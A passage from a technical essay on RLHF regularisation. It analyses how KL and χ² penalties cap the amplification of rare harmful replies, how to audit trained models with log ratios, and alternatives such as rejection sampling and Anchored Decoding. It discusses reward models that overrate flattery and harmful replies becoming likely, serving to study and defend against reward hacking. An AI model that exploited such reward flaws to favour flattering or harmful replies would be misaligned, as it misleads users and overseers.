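(The value of λ differs between the two.) Under KL alone, doubling the ratio takes a reward lead of 0.69β, whether from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. With the χ² term, the second doubling takes a lead about a million times as large as the first. The ratio therefore grows in proportion to the reward lead instead of exponentially.

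The cap follows in a few lines. The average ratio under the reference policy is 1, so the lowest ratio is at most 1, and its value of ρ + log ρ is also at most 1. Rewards differ by at most R, so the highest ratio satisfies

ρ + log ρ ≤ 1 + R/β

Since the highest ratio is at least 1, its logarithm is not negative, and

ρ ≤ 1 + R/β

At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the cap is 11 instead of 22,026, and the harmful reply's probability cannot exceed 0.0011%. Even at β = 0.001, it cannot exceed about 0.1%. A β of about 0.00001 is enough to keep the one-in-a-billion event within a tolerance of one in 10,000.

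The KL term is still useful because, with χ² alone, the best policy can give some outputs a probability of exactly zero, which breaks the rearrangement behind direct preference optimisation. Huang and colleagues show that a KL term of any positive weight prevents this. The KL term also lets the policy make low-scoring outputs exponentially rarer, so the χ² term mainly restricts increases.

The three-response example from the first section shows what the developer gives up. At β = 0.1:

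| Response | Reward | Reference probability | KL alone | KL plus χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt | 0 | 0.70 | 0.003 | 0.151 |
| Thorough | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.163 | 0.781 |
| Flattering | 1 | 0.01 | 0.834 | 0.068 |

The flattering answer becomes 6.8 times as likely instead of 83 times, and most of the probability goes to the thorough answer. This policy is much better if the reward model overrates flattery, but if the flattering answer really is the best one, the average reward falls from 0.92 to 0.46 for no benefit. No other penalty could avoid this trade-off, because any policy with an average reward of 0.92 must give the flattering answer at least 83% of the time.

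The theory behind the method has a similar limitation. Huang and colleagues guarantee that, with enough preference data, the trained policy does nearly as well as any comparison policy. The amount of data needed grows with the comparison policy's average amplification ratio. If the comparison policy always gives a good answer that the reference policy gives with probability one in a million, that average is one million. The guarantee is therefore stronger for improvements that the reference policy already produces fairly often than for those it rarely produces.

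Caps from the χ² penalty also multiply over rounds. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, ten rounds with a new reference each time allow the harmful reply's probability to grow by a factor of up to 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, which is more than enough to make that reply almost certain.

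## Checking that a trained or sampled model obeys the cap

The caps so far apply to exact optima, and a training error that is small on average can be very large for one rare output. A developer can measure amplification ratios on the trained model, or choose a sampling method that enforces a cap by construction.

### How little near-optimality guarantees

A trained policy's objective falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the tilted policy. A shortfall of 0.1β, which is 0.01 in reward at β = 0.1, therefore means a divergence of 0.1. Suppose an event has probability p under the tilted policy and s under the trained one. The divergence is smallest when training scales all responses in the event by one factor and all others by another, and it then equals

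s · log(s/p) + (1 − s) · log((1 − s)/(1 − p))

With p = 10⁻⁵, this reaches 0.1 at s = 1.6%.

With rank rewards and β = 0.1, the tilted policy gives the harmful reply a probability of exactly 10⁻⁵, ten times its reference probability. A trained policy whose objective value is within 0.01 of the maximum could make the same reply about 15,700 times as likely as the reference policy does.

| Shortfall in the objective | The same at β = 0.1 | Highest possible probability of the event |
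|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001% |
| 0.001β | 0.0001 | 0.038% |
| 0.01β | 0.001 | 0.23% |
| 0.1β | 0.01 | 1.6% |
| β | 0.1 | 11.8% |

Training would have to come within about 4 × 10⁻⁶ β of the optimum to guarantee that the event stays below twice its tilted probability. These are worst cases, in which the whole shortfall comes from one event. In practice, most of the shortfall probably comes from ordinary responses, but the objective's value doesn't show where it comes from.

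Some of the gap comes from how programs estimate the KL penalty from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that several common set-ups follow a biased gradient. Even unlimited training may then settle on a policy other than the tilted one. One popular estimator, K3, adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log ratio so that the estimate is never negative. Putting K3 in the loss gives stable training but a biased gradient, while adding it to the reward makes training collapse. Adding the plain log ratio to the reward gives stable training and an unbiased gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps K3 but reweights it to remove the bias in the KL estimate.

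### The log-ratio audit

The developer needs the trained model, the reference model and the reward exactly as training used it, after any clipping or squashing. For one prompt at a time:

1. Sample responses from the trained model. The reference model is a poor source, because all outputs with a ratio above 22,026 together have a reference probability below one in 22,026.
2. For each whole response, compute log π_new − log π_ref by adding up the differences for all its tokens, including the one that ends the response. An average per token would hide the effect of length, since a difference of 0.02 per token adds up to 10 over 500 tokens.
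3. Compare the largest log ratio with the logarithm of the cap. For rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, that is 10 for the range bound and 2.3 for rank rewards.
4. Plot the log ratio against the reward and fit a line. For the tilted policy, every response lies on a line with slope 1/β and intercept −log Z.
5. Read the responses that lie far above a line with the correct slope.

If the policy gives even one response a probability above the cap, then either the policy is not the tilted one or the developer has the wrong range, temperature or reference model.

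The regression also works when no response exceeds the cap. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.1 should change the log ratio by 1. A shallower slope suggests that training stopped early, and a steeper one suggests that the effective temperature is lower than intended. Each prompt needs its own intercept because Z varies between prompts. Responses from the trained model may all have similar rewards, so adding some from the reference model makes the slope easier to estimate. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* trains a model with the same equation by fitting the log ratio to the reward with least squares. It proves that a perfect fit on every possible response identifies the tilted policy, whichever distribution the responses come from.

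A curve instead of a line suggests a different penalty. In Vojnovic and Yun's analysis of the original GRPO penalty, a response with relative advantage a has a log ratio of −log(1 − a/β), which bends upward as a grows.

If the developer knows Z, as with rank rewards, a response's height above the theoretical line is the natural log of the ratio of its trained probability to its tilted probability. A response 7 units above the line is about 1,100 times as likely as it should be. If Z is unknown, every height is shifted by the same unknown constant, but an outlier still stands out from the other responses.

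Both probabilities should come from the same software. Training and text generation often run on different engines, which can give slightly different probabilities for the same weights. A log-probability discrepancy of 0.002 per token adds up to 1 over 500 tokens and changes the measured ratio by a factor of 2.7. The deployed sampling settings also affect the ratio. If the product always picks the most probable token, one response has probability 1 and its ratio is 1/p, even if the model passed the audit under ordinary sampling.

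### What the audit misses

An audit of sampled responses can miss a rare reply that exceeds the cap. If training has raised the harmful reply's probability from one in a million to one in 10,000, the increase is ten times the cap for rank rewards, yet a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing the reply. At twice the cap, the reply's probability would be one in 50,000, and the developer would need about 150,000 samples for that prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

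The KL curves in training logs, such as the one in *Olmo 3* (2025), are even less sensitive. If one reply's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, that would add only 0.006 to the KL.

If the developer can write down an output, both models can score it directly, without sampling. This gives its exact probability ratio, however rare the output is. Scoring a list of known dangerous replies is therefore a useful addition to the audit and takes little compute. The list doesn't cover other wordings, and a low ratio for one wording doesn't limit how much the probability of the whole event can grow.

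The audit should use unclipped log ratios, even if training used clipped ones, because clipping hides the large increases in probability that the audit is meant to find. With a clipping threshold of 3, a reply that has become 10,000 times as likely is recorded as about 20 times as likely. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* recommends clipping for a different task, estimating the average penalty from a limited sample, where a few extreme values add a lot of noise. Its rule clips a chosen fraction of the log ratios, those largest in magnitude. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses to each and 95% confidence, that fraction is 12.7%, and with a million prompts it is still 0.4%.

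### Limits on each update

PPO and GRPO already limit a probability ratio, but its denominator is the probability under the policy that generated the latest batch of responses. That policy changes throughout training, so the limit doesn't apply to the total change from the reference.

The ratio can also exceed this limit. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO's loss raises the ratio of a better-than-average action towards 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2, and has zero gradient beyond that point. If an update aimed at other responses pushes the ratio further, the loss does not lower it again.

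Their alternative requires every ratio to lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In the simplest case, the optimal update multiplies the probability of every action better than the median by 1 + ε and that of every other action by 1 − ε. Their training loss penalises deviations from this target in either direction, so it corrects overshoots. But the network only approximates the target, and the next update starts from the new policy.

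Even an exact limit of this kind compounds across tokens. A language model's action is usually one token, so the probability of a T-token response can grow by a factor of (1 + ε)^T in one update and (1 + ε)^(kT) over k updates. At ε = 0.2, a single update can make a 76-token response a million times as likely if every token reaches the limit. Such limits can make training more stable, but they are far too loose to prevent a rare output from becoming likely.

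A KL penalty has the same weakness if its reference policy changes during training. For example, the GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) has a KL coefficient of 0.04 but measures the divergence from the policy that generated the current responses.

### Training without a KL penalty

Several recent training recipes apply no KL penalty. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a 27-billion-parameter model with PPO-style clipping and no KL term. The clipping allows each token's probability to rise by up to 28%, so the probability of a 56-token output can rise a millionfold. *VideoGen-Agent* (2026) includes a KL term in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

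The reasons are mostly practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the reference model because two copies of the network would not fit in the memory of two H100 processors. *iGRPO* (2026) tried coefficients up to 0.001, found only marginal gains and chose zero for simplicity. In *Beyond Pairs* (2026), the coefficient decays to zero during training, so the final objective has no penalty.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which trains a trillion-parameter model, still keeps the KL penalty and reports that removing it caused catastrophic failure. But a small penalty may not be enough for stability. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 on arithmetic puzzles, and the reward still crashed to zero at around step 900. The paper explains that the penalty limits the average deviation from the reference but does not stop damaging updates from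 individual samples. It did not test a stronger penalty in that experiment.

Without a penalty, the reward range gives no cap, and only the trivial cap of 1/p remains. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 is hardly better for rewards between 0 and 1, because the cap from the reward range is then exp(1,000).

The developer can still measure log ratios if the starting model is available. This is possible even if memory was limited during training, because the two models can score the responses one after the other. The regression has no predicted slope in this case, and the developer must compare the ratios with a chosen tolerance instead of a theoretical cap.

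### Rejection sampling

A developer can avoid the training gap entirely by sampling from the tilted policy without training a new model. *Rejection sampling* draws a response from the reference model and accepts it with probability

exp((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest possible reward. After a rejection, it draws again. A response's chance of being drawn and accepted is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), so accepted responses follow the tilted policy exactly.

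The average acceptance probability is Z · exp(−r_max/β), and the expected number of draws is its inverse:

exp(r_max/β) / Z

The expected number of draws equals the amplification ratio of a response with the highest reward, so any cap on amplification also caps the expected number of draws. For rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1, the method needs at most 22,026 draws on average. It needs about 10 with rank rewards and 83 in the three-response example from the first section.

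If a response scores above the assumed maximum, the formula gives an acceptance probability above 1. Treating that as 1 has the same effect as clipping the reward at the assumed maximum, so this method also works with raw scores. With normally distributed scores and an assumed maximum two standard deviations above the mean, accepting one response takes 34 draws on average at β = 0.1.

When requests need 10 draws on average, about one in 20 needs more than 28. A system can stop after a fixed number of failed draws and return a fresh response from the reference model. The resulting policy is a mixture of the tilted and reference policies, so the cap still holds.

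Adjusting each token as the model writes would take less computation, but it generally gives a different distribution, because the correct probability of a token depends on everything that could follow it. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) proves that the distributions generally differ when the reward is the reference model's own log probability. In that case, tilting raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and renormalises. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely, but one has a single possible continuation and the other has ten equally likely ones. Raising only the token probabilities to this power leaves the two tokens equally likely. At β = 0.1, tilting whole responses makes the first token ten billion times as likely as the second.

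### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling can raise an output's probability by at most a factor of n, because the output has only n chances to be sampled. This cap doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds even if an unbounded reward model gives a harmful reply an extremely high score. With n = 16, a harmful reply that starts with a probability of 0.0001% stays below 0.0016%.

*Soft best-of-n* also samples n responses, but it picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most

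log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · exp(−R/β)) )

Their proof bounds the log ratio of every output by the same expression, so the fraction inside the logarithm caps the factor by which any output's probability can rise. If y is one of the samples, the chance of selecting it is 1/(1 + Σ exp((r_i − r_y)/β)), where the sum runs over the other n − 1 samples. Each term in the sum is at least exp(−R/β), which gives the denominator above.

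| Samples n | Cap at R = 1, β = 1 | Cap at R = 1, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.45 | 15.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.71 | 957 |
| 100,000 | 2.72 | 18,050 |
| No limit | 2.72 | 22,026 |

For n above 1, the cap is lower than both n and the range bound. At low temperatures it approaches n, and with many samples it approaches exp(R/β).

For ordinary best-of-n, the KL bound is log n. Aminian and colleagues note that earlier work proved a tighter bound, log n − 1 + 1/n. At n = 16, the two bounds are 2.77 and 1.84. The tighter bound limits only the average log ratio, so a single output can still become almost 16 times as likely.

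In the paper's experiment, a small language model answered adversarial prompts and another model judged the selected answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell as n grew, and softening the selection reduced this decline. According to the paper's theory, ordinary best-of-n is better when the reward is accurate.

### Filtering a trained model

A developer who wants to keep a trained model can filter its responses using the audit's log ratios. Let ρ be a response's amplification ratio and c a chosen limit. The system accepts each response with probability min(1, c/ρ) and otherwise samples again. If it accepts a fraction A of responses, no output's final ratio exceeds c/A, even if training had no KL penalty. For example, if c = 20 and the system accepts half the responses, the cap is 40.

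The filter is practical only if most ordinary responses have modest ratios. If training has changed the model so much that a typical log ratio is 15, a filter that limits the ratio itself to 20 accepts about six responses in a million.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) discards no responses, because it limits each token's distribution during generation. The method was developed to reduce copying of protected text. It combines a "risky" model that may have memorised such text with a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed material. At each step, among the distributions whose KL divergence from the safe model's is within a budget, it chooses the one closest to the risky model's. That distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

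The divergences add up along the response, so the method can guarantee that their total stays within a budget K. Tokens on which the models agree use little of the budget, and what they leave carries over to later tokens. If the prompt looks memorised, the method starts with a smaller budget, because copying tends to begin early.

In one test with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, Anchored Decoding removed at least 75% of the measured excess copying. 53% of its factual claims were correct, compared with 9% for the safe model alone, and it took about 1.1 times as long as the risky model to generate text.

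The standard version limits an average, so it doesn't cap a single output's ratio. The smallest budget in the experiments was 0.1 per token for up to 200 tokens, or K = 20. If the safe model gives a long protected passage a probability of exp(−600), a KL budget of 20 keeps the passage's probability below about 3.4%. But the same budget would let a reply that the safe model gives a one-in-a-million probability become certain, because that takes a divergence of only 13.8.

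He, Hayase and colleagues also describe a version that limits each token's largest log ratio, so no complete response can become more than exp(K) times as likely as it is under the safe model. At K = 20, the protected passage's probability is at most exp(−580). This version produced more fluent text at a given level of copying, but the text was less factual.

They suggest using the method wherever a trusted model should constrain a more capable one. For reward tilting, the reference policy could serve as the trusted model, which would cap the total change no matter how training went. But matching the range bound of 22,026 requires K = 10, or 0.05 per token over 200 tokens, which is half the smallest budget they tested.
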